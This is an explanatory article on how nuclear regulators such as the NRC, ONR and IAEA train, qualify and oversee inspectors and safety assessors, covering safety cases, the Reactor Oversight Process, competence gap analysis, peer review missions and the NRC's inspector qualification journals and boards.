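# How nuclear regulators train, qualify and oversee their inspectors and safety assessors, and what AI institutes can learn from it

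## What do nuclear inspectors and safety assessors do?

A nuclear regulator is a public body that decides who may build and run a nuclear plant, sets the conditions, and checks that the operator keeps to them. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in Great Britain the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and in Japan, since 2012, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna publishes safety standards for national regulators and reviews how they apply them, but it does not license plants.

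Most of a regulator's technical work is inspection or assessment. Inspectors go to the plant and check what happens there. Assessors, whom the NRC calls technical reviewers, read the operator's written argument that the plant is safe and decide whether the argument is sound.

### Who is responsible for safety

The company that holds a nuclear site's licence, called the licensee, is responsible for safety however closely the regulator watches. Under Article 9 of an international treaty, the *Convention on nuclear safety*, each member state must ensure that "prime responsibility" for an installation's safety rests with the licence holder, and must take steps to see that the holder meets it. According to ONR's *A guide to Nuclear Regulation in the UK* (2016), the licensee is legally responsible for safety, the government makes nuclear policy, and ONR alone sets regulatory standards and takes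 regulatory decisions. The NRC writes the requirements, licenses plants and their control room staff, and carries out inspections, but stresses that it does not operate plants.

There is a practical reason for this. The licensee's people are at the plant day and night, control its maintenance and budget, and know its history, while the regulator has a handful of staff there at most. If the regulator also designed the remedy for each problem, its inspectors would later have to judge their own work, and the licensee could say that it had only followed instructions. ONR's *General inspection guide* therefore advises inspectors who find a breach to explain what is wrong and why, but to avoid prescribing a particular solution. Inspectors should also be slow to accept documents from the licensee, because taking one away might be seen as tacit acceptance of everything in it. Where they can, they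 note the document's reference and leave it on site.

### The written argument and the working plant

An assessor's work centres on the safety case. ONR uses the term for all the documentation that a designer or licensee develops to demonstrate high standards of nuclear safety and radioactive waste management, and for any part of it submitted to the regulator. A safety case can therefore cover a whole power station or a single piece of equipment. A condition of the site licence requires British licensees to have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

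ONR defines assessment as reaching an independent and informed judgement on whether a safety case is adequate. It groups its assessors by discipline, such as structural integrity, electrical engineering, human factors (how people and equipment work together) and fault studies (analysing what happens when something breaks). It recruits people with high technical qualifications and long experience in nuclear or other hazardous industries. An assessor assesses the safety case against ONR's published Safety Assessment Principles and may visit the site to check that the plant matches the documents. A colleague then reviews the assessment report, and a senior inspector authorises it.

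Inspectors watch work at the plant, look at equipment and procedures, and question staff. A typical ONR inspection lasts between half a day and a few days, with preparation starting a month or two earlier. To prepare, the inspector reads the licensee's arrangements, picks out the claims in them about equipment and people, and works out where on the site to look for evidence. ONR also advises inspectors to set aside time to walk around the site, for example to watch a shift handover, look at fire barriers and leaks, and talk to workers as well as managers.

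ONR appoints its assessors as nuclear inspectors too, so a "specialist inspector" in a British document may be someone who spends most of the year reading safety cases.

Operating limits show the difference between the two jobs. These are the values, such as temperatures or pressures, within which operators must keep the plant. ONR has one guide for assessing how a licensee derived its limits and another for inspecting whether the site complies with them. Both checks are necessary because a licensee may calculate a limit wrongly or fail to keep to a correct one. In its safety guide on the work of regulators, the IAEA also expects assessment findings to guide inspections, and inspections to identify issues for assessment. ONR asks inspectors to talk to the specialists who assessed a licensee's earlier submissions before examining its safety documentation, since persistent weaknesses in those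 submissions are a good guide to where to look.

### One modification, from proposal to close-out

Suppose a British licensee wants to replace the pumps that cool a reactor after shutdown. Licence Condition 22 governs such changes. ONR's *LC22* (2026), a guide for the inspectors who check compliance with the condition, describes the process.

The licensee first classifies the change by the harm it could do if it were designed or carried out badly. This estimate should normally give no credit for safety systems or other interventions that might reduce the harm. The scheme that ONR gives its inspectors as a benchmark has four categories. The top category covers changes that could cause a significant hazard off the site, such as a radiation dose above 5 millisieverts, which is five times the annual legal limit for a member of the public. A change to the pumps that keep nuclear fuel from overheating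 would probably fall into this category. Changes in the top category usually need ONR's approval in advance. For the second category the licensee informs ONR, and changes in the third and fourth do not normally come before the regulator.

If a company grades a change too low, the change does not go to the assessors. Inspectors therefore check the grading later, and also check that nobody has split one serious modification into several that look harmless.

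Next the licensee's engineers write the safety justification. For the pumps, it would cover how they perform in normal running and during faults, the risk of damaging neighbouring equipment during installation, and any new demands on the operators. For a change this significant, the company has people independent of the project review the justification, and its nuclear safety committee considers it. The licensee sends it to ONR only after these internal reviews, and its schedule must leave ONR time for its own assessment.

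The assessors then review it. A fault studies specialist might ask whether the cooling would still be sufficient if one new pump failed just as the site lost its power supply. An electrical engineer might ask whether the standby generators can start the new motors. If ONR has specified that the work needs its consent, the licensee may not begin, or move from one stage to the next, without it. ONR can also order the licensee to halt the work.

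Once the assessors have finished with a design that ought to be safe, someone has to check on site that it was installed correctly and that the operators know how to run it. The site inspector chooses a representative sample of open modifications, which may not include the pumps. If it does, the inspector checks that the work was approved before it started, that competent people released each hold point (a stage at which work must stop until someone authorises the next), and that the installed pumps match the approved drawings. The maintenance schedule, operating instructions and training must have been updated for the new equipment, and any temporary equipment must have been removed. The inspector also reviews the full list of modifications, because a large number that are finished but not formally closed out may point to a wider weakness in the company's training or management.

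### Detailed rules and goal-setting law

Countries differ in how much detail the regulator specifies. A prescriptive regulator tells licensees what they must do, while a goal-setting regulator tells them what they must achieve and leaves them to propose and justify the means. The United States leans towards prescription, with detailed requirements for design, construction and operation and a set of technical specifications for each plant. ONR describes the British regime as generally goal-setting. But some British licence conditions are quite prescriptive, and the NRC calls its oversight of reactors "performance-based".

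A British site licence carries 36 conditions, many of which require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for matters such as training, maintenance or modifications. Arrangements are adequate if ONR judges, on evidence, that they meet the high standards expected of the industry in Britain and abroad. A general duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) underlies the conditions. A licensee must continue reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

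For example, if a rule requires the operator to test a pump every three months and the pump to deliver a stated flow, an inspector needs the records and a sound understanding of the test. If the law requires only adequate arrangements, the inspector has to decide whether testing every three months is often enough for that pump in that plant. This takes knowledge of how such pumps fail and what other operators do, and a sense of when extra testing is no longer worthwhile.

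ONR argues that goal-setting leaves companies free to innovate and to adopt practices that suit their own plant. But it also means that two competent inspectors may answer the same question differently. The IAEA wants regulations to be flexible enough for developing technology, but it also says that an important objective of regulations and guides is to prevent subjectivity in decisions by individual staff. ONR limits the influence of personal opinion through published principles, technical guides and peer review. Staff must still be able to apply this guidance to plants its writers did not have in mind, so the British system depends more heavily on the quality of the individual.

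### The US Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC has also had trouble with subjectivity. Until 2000 it rated plants through the systematic assessment of licensee performance. King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, recalls in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that critics considered this scheme "inconsistent, highly subjective, and lacking transparency". The Reactor Oversight Process replaced it in April 2000 and is still in force.

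The NRC divides plant safety into seven "cornerstones". Four concern the reactor: preventing events that could start an accident, maintaining the systems that would respond to such events, keeping the barriers around the radioactive material intact, and preparing for emergencies. The other three are radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and physical protection against sabotage. Licensees report performance indicators to the NRC every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. Inspectors cover what the indicators don't measure, verify the reported figures, and review how well licensees find and fix their own problems.

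Every operating plant receives at least the baseline inspection programme. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors permanently at each site to do part of it, and specialists from four regional offices and headquarters do the rest. King puts the programme at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors, slightly below the 2,165 in 2000. In March 2026, the NRC voted for changes that contribute to a 38 percent cut.

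When an inspector documents a deficiency, which the NRC calls a finding, a set procedure decides how much it matters. An initial screen picks out findings that do not significantly raise the risk, and these are green. The others go on to a fuller risk assessment, which may involve the agency's risk experts and further review by the plant's own staff. In the terms of the NRC's *ROP Framework*, the possible results are:

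| Colour of finding | Importance to safety or security |
|---|---|
| Green | Very low |
| White | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | Substantial |
| Red | High |

The colours of a plant's findings and indicators together determine which of five levels of regulatory response applies. At the lowest level, the NRC carries out only the baseline inspections. At higher levels, it adds inspections and meetings with senior managers, and in the worst case it can suspend the operating licence. A green finding normally brings no formal enforcement, but the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) confirms that licensees must still correct every non-compliance.

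ONR also uses colours, but a British green or amber describes a whole inspection, while an American colour describes a single deficiency. ONR inspectors compare what they found with a list of typical findings and choose the rating that fits best overall. The American procedure leaves less of the weighing to the inspector's judgement, but someone must still notice that something is wrong before it can be graded.

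### Qualification, accreditation and legal powers

Qualification and accreditation are easy to confuse. Qualification is a regulator's formal decision, after training and testing, that a person may do a defined kind of work independently. Accreditation is an outside body's confirmation that an organisation or programme, such as a testing laboratory or a company's training scheme, meets a published standard. It does not prove that any particular employee is good at the job.

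Inspectors' legal powers come from statute. A British inspector carries a warrant that confers powers such as entering a site and demanding information. Inspectors receive a limited warrant first and a full one later. Every licensed site has a nominated inspector with a full warrant, who is ONR's main contact there. Ultimate authority over decisions rests with the Chief Nuclear Inspector, whose office Parliament created. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet ONR Independence*, the Chief Nuclear Inspector is directly accountable for all of ONR's regulatory decisions.

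An inspector may have a full warrant to enter a site but not understand its control software. ONR therefore tells inspectors to give advice and make judgements only where they are suitably qualified and have the authority, and to call in a specialist for other matters.

### Why competence matters so much here

King's 2,012 hours come to about 39 hours a week, for two reactors that may run day and night. ONR acknowledges the same limit, saying that its inspectors work "on a sampling basis" and calling an inspection a "snapshot in time". Nearly everything at a plant happens with no regulator watching, so a great deal depends on what inspectors choose to look at and whether they recognise a fault that is in plain view.

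Mistakes also do not necessarily come to light by themselves. Much of the equipment that matters most in an accident stands idle until it is needed, and a standby pump that will not start can look exactly like one that will. A bad assumption in a safety case can also go unnoticed for years if the fault it concerns never occurs. The NRC counts "accident sequence precursors", which King notes include cases in which safety equipment was degraded or unavailable although no accident had begun. The yearly number has fallen by about 60 percent over 25 years, which is good evidence that American plants have improved, but it includes only the conditions that somebody discovered.

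Minor findings can lead inspectors to major problems. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts spent from September 2015 until 2019 in the fourth of the NRC's five columns of regulatory response. A speaker in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), arguing against plans to loosen the oversight process, pointed out that three white findings had put it there, without any of the more serious yellow or red ones. Those findings led the NRC to look more closely, and its inspectors then found major problems. If inspectors had let the first three deficiencies pass, the NRC would not have had that reason to investigate further.

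## How does a regulator work out which skills and how many people it needs?

The *Convention on nuclear safety* makes licence holders responsible for safety, and Article 8 also requires each member state to have a regulatory body with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". The article gives no figures, but member states must report on how they carry out their obligations, and according to the IAEA (2024) they answer questions from other members at periodic review meetings.

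The IAEA's safety standards go further. Requirement 18 of GSR Part 1, the standard on the legal and regulatory framework for safety, calls for a regulator to have enough qualified and competent staff for the nature and number of the facilities it must regulate. The regulator must write a human resources plan that states how many people it needs and what they must know and be able to do. The plan must cover recruitment and include a strategy for coping when qualified staff leave. The regulator must also base its training programme on an analysis of the competences it needs.

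The IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018), known as GSG-12, recommends ways to meet these requirements. For example, a regulator that asks outside experts for help should have enough competence of its own to evaluate their work.

Two IAEA publications set out a working method in more detail. *Managing Regulatory Body Competence*, published in 2013 as Safety Reports Series No. 79, explains how to organise the whole effort, from analysis to training and hiring. Apart from the requirements it quotes, it is expert opinion, based partly on a questionnaire that 20 regulators answered in 2010. *Methodology for the Systematic Assessment of the Regulatory Competence Needs (SARCoN)*, published in 2015 as TECDOC-1757, takes managers through the analysis step by step and comes with software. Neither is compulsory, so a regulator may use its own method.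 The NRC has its own list of competences for inspectors.

### Four groups of competences

The IAEA defines competence as the combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes a person needs for a particular job. It doubts that training alone can produce the right attitudes, because they come partly from the organisation's culture. It sorts a regulator's competences into four "quadrants", which contain 18 areas in total.

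| Group | Areas it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory and organisational basis | Law, regulatory policy, regulations and guides, the regulator's management system | Understanding the powers of the regulator and its staff |
| Technical disciplines | Basic, applied and specialised science and technology | Understanding the reliability of the software that controls a plant |
| Regulatory practices | Assessment, authorisation, inspection, enforcement, writing regulations | Recognising a possible breach of the rules by observation |
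| Personal and behavioural competences | Analysis, self-management, communication, teamwork, leadership, safety culture | Staying committed to a team's objectives after colleagues have rejected one's own ideas |

The IAEA expects every recruit to need some training, most often in the law and the regulator's own practices. An engineer from a reactor design company, for example, may know more about pumps than anyone at the regulator but not know how to write an assessment report that would support a refusal.

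The IAEA also gives sample lists of tasks with the areas that matter most for each. Interviewing people at a plant, for instance, requires technical knowledge, a grasp of the regulations and all six personal areas. The lists rest on expert judgement, and some entries are odd. For example, the IAEA marks no technical area for the inspector's task of judging whether a facility is safe, although it marks all three for inspection as a whole. This is a good reason to follow the IAEA's advice that regulators adapt the lists to their own organisation.

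### From tasks to required levels

SARCoN starts with the regulator's functions. Managers write down what each unit is for, including units that don't exist yet, and then list the tasks each unit must do. An assessment unit, for example, has to examine safety cases, notice missing information, ask for an inspection when the documents leave doubt, and write up its conclusions. The IAEA also counts support such as administration and legal help as a function, so a staffing plan that covers only inspectors and assessors is incomplete.

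Managers then take each task and decide what level of competence it requires in each area. There are three levels:

- Basic is general competence in the area.
- Medium is enough for routine cases.
- High is for more sophisticated cases, or for strategic work.

If a task does not involve an area, the manager enters "not applicable". The IAEA suggests more exact definitions of the levels for each group and encourages regulators to write their own. For a specialised technology, a person at Basic has a degree in a related field but no specific training or practical experience in that technology. A person at Medium has some nuclear experience and either has an advanced degree or is an experienced practitioner. A person at High is a recognised expert within the regulator, and perhaps in the country or the world.

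A post usually combines several tasks, and its required level of knowledge in an area is the highest that any task needs. If one task requires High knowledge of an area, two require Medium and one requires Basic, the post requires High. This makes sense because the holder has to do the hardest part of the job. But one difficult task that comes up every few years can raise the requirement for everyone in that post, and it may be cheaper to give the task to a single specialist.

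The IAEA points out that the people who carry out the technical work usually need the deepest technical knowledge, while their managers need an overall understanding.

The suggested technical levels are based largely on degrees and years of experience. These are easy to check and help managers apply the scale consistently, but they are indirect evidence of competence. Two assessors with the same doctorate and ten years in the industry would probably receive the same rating, even if only one of them regularly found errors in safety cases. A competence profile records what the regulator believes its people can do, so the regulator also has to look at their work to learn how they perform. The IAEA recommends performance reviews and feedback from licensees as exercises separate from the profile.

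### Rating the staff

Staff next rate their own competence in each area without seeing the required level, which could bias their answers. The IAEA recommends that managers also rate them, and that staff and managers discuss any differences.

Both ratings are opinions, and SARCoN includes no examination to check them against. An assessor who has never come across a certain kind of software fault may not realise there is something to learn about it. The manager's rating is a useful second view on teamwork or report writing, but it is less useful on a narrow technical subject, where the manager may well know less than the person being rated. Staff may also overrate themselves if they expect the answers to affect their promotion, or underrate themselves to get on a course. The IAEA asks them to be honest, and a regulator can make that easier by keeping the exercise separate from decisions about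 pay.

SARCoN calculates gaps by scoring the levels as 1 for Basic, 2 for Medium and 3 for High, with 0 for no competence or no requirement. The gap is the required level minus the actual level. If a person exceeds the requirement, the gap is zero, and the surplus does not count towards anything else.

### A worked example with five assessors

The table below uses invented numbers for a team of five assessors, A to E. The first number in each cell is the assessor's actual level, and the number in brackets is the level the post requires.

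| Competence area | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations and guides | 2 (2) | 3 (2) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 1 (2) | 2.0 (2.0) | 1 |
| Severe accident analysis | 1 (1) | 3 (2) | 3 (2) | 1 (2) | 1 (2) | 1.8 (1.8) | 2 |
| Control software | 3 (3) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1.4 (1.4) | 0 |
| Assessment practice | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 1 (2) | 2.0 (2.2) | 1 |
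| Communication | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 3 (2) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 2.2 (2.0) | 0 |

The team has four gaps. E, a recent recruit, has three of them and D has the other. The averages don't show these gaps because B and C exceed their own requirements by four levels in total. Over all 25 ratings, the team's average and the average requirement are both 1.88. SARCoN avoids this problem by giving no credit for a surplus.

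The control software row has no gap, but it is where the team is most vulnerable. A is the only person above Basic, and even routine cases take someone at Medium. If A falls ill, nobody can properly assess a software submission. (B is the only one at High in assessment practice, but there three colleagues can at least do the routine work.)

Suppose A resigns and the manager repeats the exercise with the four who remain. All four still meet the software requirement for their posts, so the calculated gap is still zero. The manager will find a gap only by keeping A's empty post in the table, with an actual level of 0 against a required 3.

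A manager can find such weak points by counting how many people reach Medium and High in each row, then removing one person at a time and recounting. SARCoN's gap calculation does not include this check, but a regulator needs something similar to meet GSR Part 1's requirement for a strategy to deal with staff departures.

### Training, hiring or outside support

Managers rank the gaps by their importance to the regulator's work and choose a way to fill each one. Sometimes they can move a person whose skills fit another post better. Otherwise the main choices are training, recruitment and outside support.

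E's gaps are the easiest to close. E needs to go from Basic to Medium in three areas where B is already at High, so the obvious solution is a course followed by supervised work with B. D could learn accident analysis from B or C in the same way. Training one of them to be a second software expert would take much longer, so the regulator may prefer to hire one. The IAEA notes that recruits with industry experience usually need less training than graduates, but may bring views on safety that do not fit the regulator's mission.

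The regulator could also send software questions to a technical support organisation, a separate expert body that analyses safety questions for regulators. The IAEA says that at least one senior expert on the regulator's own staff must then know the subject well enough to be a "knowledgeable customer", who can specify the work, supervise it and judge the result. In this team only A could do that, so the contract would reduce A's workload but not the team's dependence on A.

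The IAEA considers it good practice to repeat the whole exercise about every three years, and sooner after a reorganisation or when the regulator takes on new functions.

### From skills to numbers of people

A gap table shows whether staff have the right skills, but not whether there are enough staff. The IAEA tells managers to find out whether a gap comes from a lack of competence or a lack of staff, because training doesn't fix a staff shortage. To estimate how many people it needs, a regulator must also consider the volume of work. Suppose the team above receives 12 software submissions a year and each takes 25 working days to assess, for a total of 300 days (again, the figures are invented). If A has 200 days a year for assessment after leave, training and meetings, the regulator needs one and a half people like A, even though A has no competence gap.

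The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are uncertain. Licensees may postpone their projects, and a poor safety case can take twice as long to assess as a good one. SARCoN therefore recommends that regulators plan for retirements, resignations, handover periods, new plants and plants that will close. For a country with no nuclear power, IRDP's *Staffing, Training, and Technical Support*, an undated paper on setting up a regulator, gives a rule of thumb of about 40 staff to license the first reactor and about 30 more when licensing of the second begins. According to the paper, filling these posts will take several years. The figures are useful for a first budget, but a government would have to adjust them for the type of reactor and the amount of work it intends to send to outside experts.

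### How outsiders review a regulator's staffing

A government that wants an independent opinion of its regulatory system can invite an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, in which senior regulators from other countries compare the system with the IAEA's standards. The host first assesses itself and sends the results to the team with supporting documents. The team studies these, interviews managers and staff, and makes recommendations and suggestions, each with the IAEA text it is based on. Some years later, a follow-up mission checks what the country has done about them.

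The mission to the United Kingdom in October 2019 produced 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024), seven regulators from seven countries returned in January 2024 and closed 19 recommendations and 10 suggestions. Three of the 2019 recommendations concerned staffing, all at British bodies other than ONR that regulate work with radiation.

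The Health and Safety Executive, whose duties include giving consent for work with high-risk radiation sources, was not inspecting often enough, and the 2019 team told it to appoint more inspectors. It got funding to go from five specialist radiation inspectors to nine. In 2024, after six recruitment campaigns, it still had only five, two of them in training, and was carrying out about as many inspections as before. The IAEA team left the recommendation open. The target of nine was based partly on the executive's expectation that a new rule requiring applicants to submit a safety assessment would improve the way they worked and so reduce the need for enforcement.

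The Care Quality Commission, which oversees the use of radiation in medicine, had more success. It increased its staff for this work from six to ten, helped by competitive salaries, and filled every post by August 2023. It also collected data on who was using which radiation sources, so that it could inspect the riskier ones more often, and the team closed that recommendation.

In 2019, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency had no competence framework for its radioactive substances department, which was 35 percent understaffed. By 2024 it had written a framework, a guide to assessing staff against it and a directory of training courses, and was using them in annual reviews. But a quarter of the posts were still vacant, and the human resources plan that reviewers had asked for in 2019 did not yet exist. The reviewers closed the recommendation anyway, because of the progress so far and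 their confidence that the agency would finish the work. Counting the recommendations a regulator has closed is therefore not enough to establish whether it has the staff it needs. The IAEA also warns against comparing the number of recommendations between countries.

Missions can uncover serious shortages. *Regulator Facing 'Critical Situation', Says IAEA* (Dalton, 2019) reported that a team had used that phrase about human resources at Armenia's regulator, which was short of qualified and experienced staff. But a mission takes place only when a government asks for one, so a country with a weak regulator can put it off. Missions are also short. The British follow-up covered more than a dozen organisations in a week. In that time, a team can establish from documents and interviews that posts are empty or that a training plan is missing. It is much less likely to discover whether the assessors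 in post would notice a bad assumption in a safety case.

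## How does the US regulator qualify a reactor inspector?

The NRC lets new inspectors carry out the full range of inspections on their own only after a senior official has certified them as fully qualified. The rules are in the NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), Chapter 1245 of the agency's Inspection Manual. This edition took effect on 18 June 2025. The manual's contents list of 28 August (NRC, 2026) still listed it as current, although the agency had revised three of the chapter's appendices in the meantime.

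Suppose one of the NRC's regional offices hires Ruth, a mechanical engineer who has worked for a pump manufacturer but never at a nuclear plant. She will train as an operations inspector, one of 16 classifications that also include fire protection, radiation protection and cybersecurity. Ruth has 24 months to complete three qualification journals and satisfy a qualification board. The first journal introduces the agency and the job, the second covers skills that every inspector needs, and the third covers the technical knowledge for her speciality. If she were training as a resident inspector, she could take a separate route that the NRC added in June 2025.

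### The basic journal and the work it permits

A journal lists courses, study tasks and field tasks, and ends with a card for signatures. For nearly every activity, the NRC's *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025) lists what Ruth will have to explain or do at the end, and usually how many hours the activity should take. When she is ready, she goes through these points with her supervisor or a qualified colleague, and the supervisor signs the card.

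Most of the 27 study activities are about the agency and its procedures. Ruth spends about 11 hours on the NRC's history and organisation, for example, and learns how to handle a safety allegation from a plant worker and what to do when a journalist calls. She also completes six field activities. One of the shortest, a control room visit of about three hours, includes the task "Go to the control room with an inspector and observe appropriate protocol." Afterwards, Ruth must be able to describe the layout and staffing, say what information inspectors gather there, and explain why an inspector must never operate the controls, even in an emergency.

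For another field activity, Ruth watches a qualified inspector carry out a whole inspection, from the opening meeting with the licensee to the closing one. She then takes part in an inspection, drafting some of the plan and doing some of the work. The NRC does not set a number of inspections for this activity, so she continues until she can satisfy her supervisor.

The NRC allows about 45 hours for learning to document findings. Ruth practises deciding whether a problem is serious enough to report, grading it, and writing it up. She also learns how careless wording in a report can impose a new requirement on a licensee or make a rule harder to enforce.

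Most recruits take several months to complete this journal. Ruth's supervisor then certifies her as a basic inspector, and she may carry out some inspection procedures, or small parts of several, under detailed supervision. The NRC does not expect her to reach conclusions independently, explain the agency's position on an unsettled issue or act as its spokesperson.

These limits are harder to maintain when the agency is short of staff. In 2020, the NRC added a 24-hour field activity on emergencies because partly qualified inspectors were covering sites during shortages and feedback had revealed gaps in their knowledge. An inspector at Ruth's level may be the only NRC representative on site when an emergency begins, so Ruth now has to show that she can find the emergency equipment, reach the response centres and check how the licensee has classified the event.

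### The general and technical journals

Ruth can work on the other two journals at the same time. The general proficiency journal is common to nearly all specialities and develops inspection, teamwork and interpersonal skills. The journal's courses cover communication, interviewing, dealing with the media, field techniques, safety culture and root cause analysis (tracing a failure to its underlying causes), according to the NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023). The journal also has its own study and field activities. The programme as a whole develops four areas of competence that closely match the IAEA's four groups.

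The third journal is specific to Ruth's job. The NRC's *Reactor Operations Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023) includes a full series of courses on one type of reactor, eight study activities and nine field activities. The agency's estimates for the study activities add up to 198 hours, or about five working weeks. The first field activity takes another 80 hours. In it, Ruth follows safety systems through the plant to check that the equipment is correctly set up and maintained, and that the operators' procedures for using it make sense.

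Several tasks use the licensee's real paperwork. When a piece of safety equipment has a defect, the licensee must decide whether it is still "operable", meaning able to do its safety job. One of Ruth's tasks is to review "at least two recently completed operability evaluations involving a risk-significant system". She compares the evaluations with the NRC's guidance and checks that any temporary measures are in place and will work. She then discusses with a qualified inspector what questions to ask to find out whether the licensee's decision was justified.

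Ruth also practises grading findings on four written scenarios. In one, a licensee calculated that certain ventilation instruments would work at 95 volts, below the voltage the manufacturer specified. The calculation relied on a single test of the instruments then in service. The licensee later replaced some parts without testing the new ones at 95 volts, so the original test was no longer enough to support the calculation. Ruth must decide whether this finding is green or needs a more detailed risk evaluation, and justify her answer.

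In another scenario, a cracked steam generator tube leaks and the operators shut down the reactor. NRC inspectors review test data from the previous refuelling outage and find a clear sign of the crack. The licensee's analysts had not reported it because it did not meet their reporting criteria and nobody had adjusted the tests for heavy interference in the signal. Ruth has to distinguish the licensee's mistake, a poor method of examining the tubes, from the degraded tube that resulted, and explain how the two are connected.

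The scenarios are good practice in weighing evidence, but all four describe a problem that someone has already found. They do not test whether Ruth would have noticed the unsupported 95 volts in a long calculation. She has to learn to spot such problems mainly in the field, from the inspectors who accompany her.

### Examinations and credit for experience

Some courses end with a written examination, and the pass mark for most of these is 70 percent. If Ruth fails an examination, she studies the material she got wrong and takes another examination on it. If she fails the course, her division director may let her repeat it. For courses with no examination, the NRC requires her only to attend every session and complete the class activities.

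Ruth may not have to complete every part of a journal. Her branch chief, the manager in charge of her group, can accept earlier work or training instead, and must record the reasons. Her years with pumps might, for instance, count towards the course on power plant engineering. The division director can choose to test her knowledge in an examination. The NRC has encouraged managers to give credit for earlier work or training since 2018, following an internal review of inspector training. This saves experienced recruits from repeating what they know, but without an examination it depends on a manager's judgement of work done for another employer.

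Regional offices may not add their own requirements, and only the programme office at headquarters can approve departures from the chapter, so inspectors in every region have to meet the same requirements.

### The qualification board

When Ruth has all her signatures, she appears before a board of at least three people. The NRC recommends a mix of ranks, from an inspector at her own level to a division director. The chair must be at least a branch chief and cannot be her immediate supervisor, but her supervisor should watch if possible.

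The board usually takes about two hours. The chair divides the topics among the members so that their questions cover all the knowledge, skills and attitudes on the agency's list. The NRC tells boards to ask few technical questions and to avoid testing factual recall at length. Instead, members describe realistic situations and ask what the candidate would do.

In an invented example, a member might say that a standby pump failed a test late on a Friday, and that the plant manager insists the test equipment was at fault. Ruth would have to say which requirements apply, what evidence she would ask for, when she would call her branch chief and how she would deal with the manager. She would need her technical knowledge to answer, but memorized details such as the pump's rated flow would not help her much.

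The NRC sets no numerical pass mark for the board. If the members are satisfied, they recommend full qualification, sometimes after Ruth has looked up a few points and a member has checked her answers. If they find a weakness that needs formal remedial work, they describe it in writing, and she later goes before a second board. At least one of the original members must sit on that board, which concentrates on the weak areas but can explore others. If the members believe that remedial work could not correct the deficiencies, they recommend against any further remedial work or another examination. The board only makes a recommendation, and for regional staff the regional administrator decides.

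The chair also sends the results, without Ruth's name, to headquarters within 30 days. This helps the agency spot weaknesses that many candidates share, which may mean the training is at fault.

Experienced colleagues can learn a good deal about a candidate's judgement from two hours of questions, but Ruth only has to describe what she would do, so the format may favour people who talk well. The NRC also lets boards reuse earlier questions and recommends a mock board as preparation, which makes it easier for candidates to rehearse their answers. The NRC tests the examiners of control room operators more directly, by having a certified chief examiner watch each new examiner give a complete operating test and assess their performance.

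### The separate route for resident inspectors

The resident route relies much more on watching people work. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) is based on a job-task analysis, a study that breaks a job into the tasks a person must be able to do. Two groups of high-performing senior residents and recently qualified ones identified the essential tasks, then checked their list against the analysis behind the older programme to make sure nothing was missing.

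A trainee normally goes through three phases:

- In the fundamental phase, the trainee gets ready to work at a plant, obtains site access and practises taking down a safety allegation.
- In the basic phase, the trainee learns a resident's daily work under direct supervision. This includes reading operators' logs, touring the control room and completing inspections under two or three baseline procedures while a qualified inspector watches.
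- In the apprentice phase, the trainee does the day-to-day work at a site independently and learns the more complex parts from the senior resident inspector.

The NRC requires only four courses or course series and lets the trainee and mentor decide how else to prepare. When trainees believe they can do a task alone, they ask a mentor to assess them. The mentor watches, then records "met standards" or "not ready yet", what happened, and the reasons for the verdict. Trainees may practise as often as they need. A mentor or supervisor who notices a gap in a trainee's knowledge can still send them on a course.

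Some tasks train apprentices to make a habit of noticing things. During an inspection, for instance, they must "observe any other plant activities or conditions occurring in the area" and identify problems outside the procedure they are following. Apprentices must also show how to calm a heated conversation with a licensee.

Before a trainee moves to a site, the branch chief or a qualified substitute carries out a site readiness assessment. The trainee leads a plant tour, prepares and conducts part of an inspection, and identifies potential concerns. The trainee must also respond correctly to signs of wrongdoing by the licensee's employees and misconduct by NRC employees. The assessor may ask questions, but should base the decision on watching the trainee do these tasks in real or simulated conditions.

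The last step is a practical assessment in four parts, which a board of at least three people conducts over two to three hours. In the first part, the candidate grades a problem and explains the result. The board then alters some details and asks how the result would change. The second part is a simulated emergency. The candidate goes to the control room, reports to headquarters, checks how the licensee has classified the event and then gives a spoken summary. The third part covers receiving an allegation and protecting the identity of the person who makes it, and the fourth covers ethics and wrongdoing.

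Candidates receive the cases for presentation and discussion 30 to 45 days in advance. Each board member assesses the candidate separately before the group discusses its recommendation, so a senior member is less likely to sway the others. The NRC does not require separate assessments from the boards that examine other inspectors. Candidates who are not ready get more practice and another assessment. If they fall short a second time, their managers must ask the human resources office what to do next.

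### What the two routes test

| | Journals and qualification board | Resident route |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | A set list in each journal | Four required, others if needed |
| How trainees show they can do a task | Mostly by discussing it with a supervisor or qualified inspector, with some supervised field work | By doing it while a mentor watches |
| Work allowed before full qualification | Limited tasks under detailed supervision | A resident's daily duties, after the site readiness assessment |
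| Final test | Questions about realistic situations | A prepared case, a simulated emergency, an allegation and ethical problems |
| If the candidate falls short | Remedial work and a second board, or refusal | More practice and another assessment |

The older route gives the NRC better evidence that an inspector has covered the whole syllabus, while the newer one better shows that the inspector can do the work, because several people have watched them do it. The newer route also depends more on mentors, who can pass someone who is not ready if they are too generous or too busy to watch closely. The NRC tries to prevent this by giving mentors common notes on how to assess each task and telling managers to relieve mentors of some of their own inspections.

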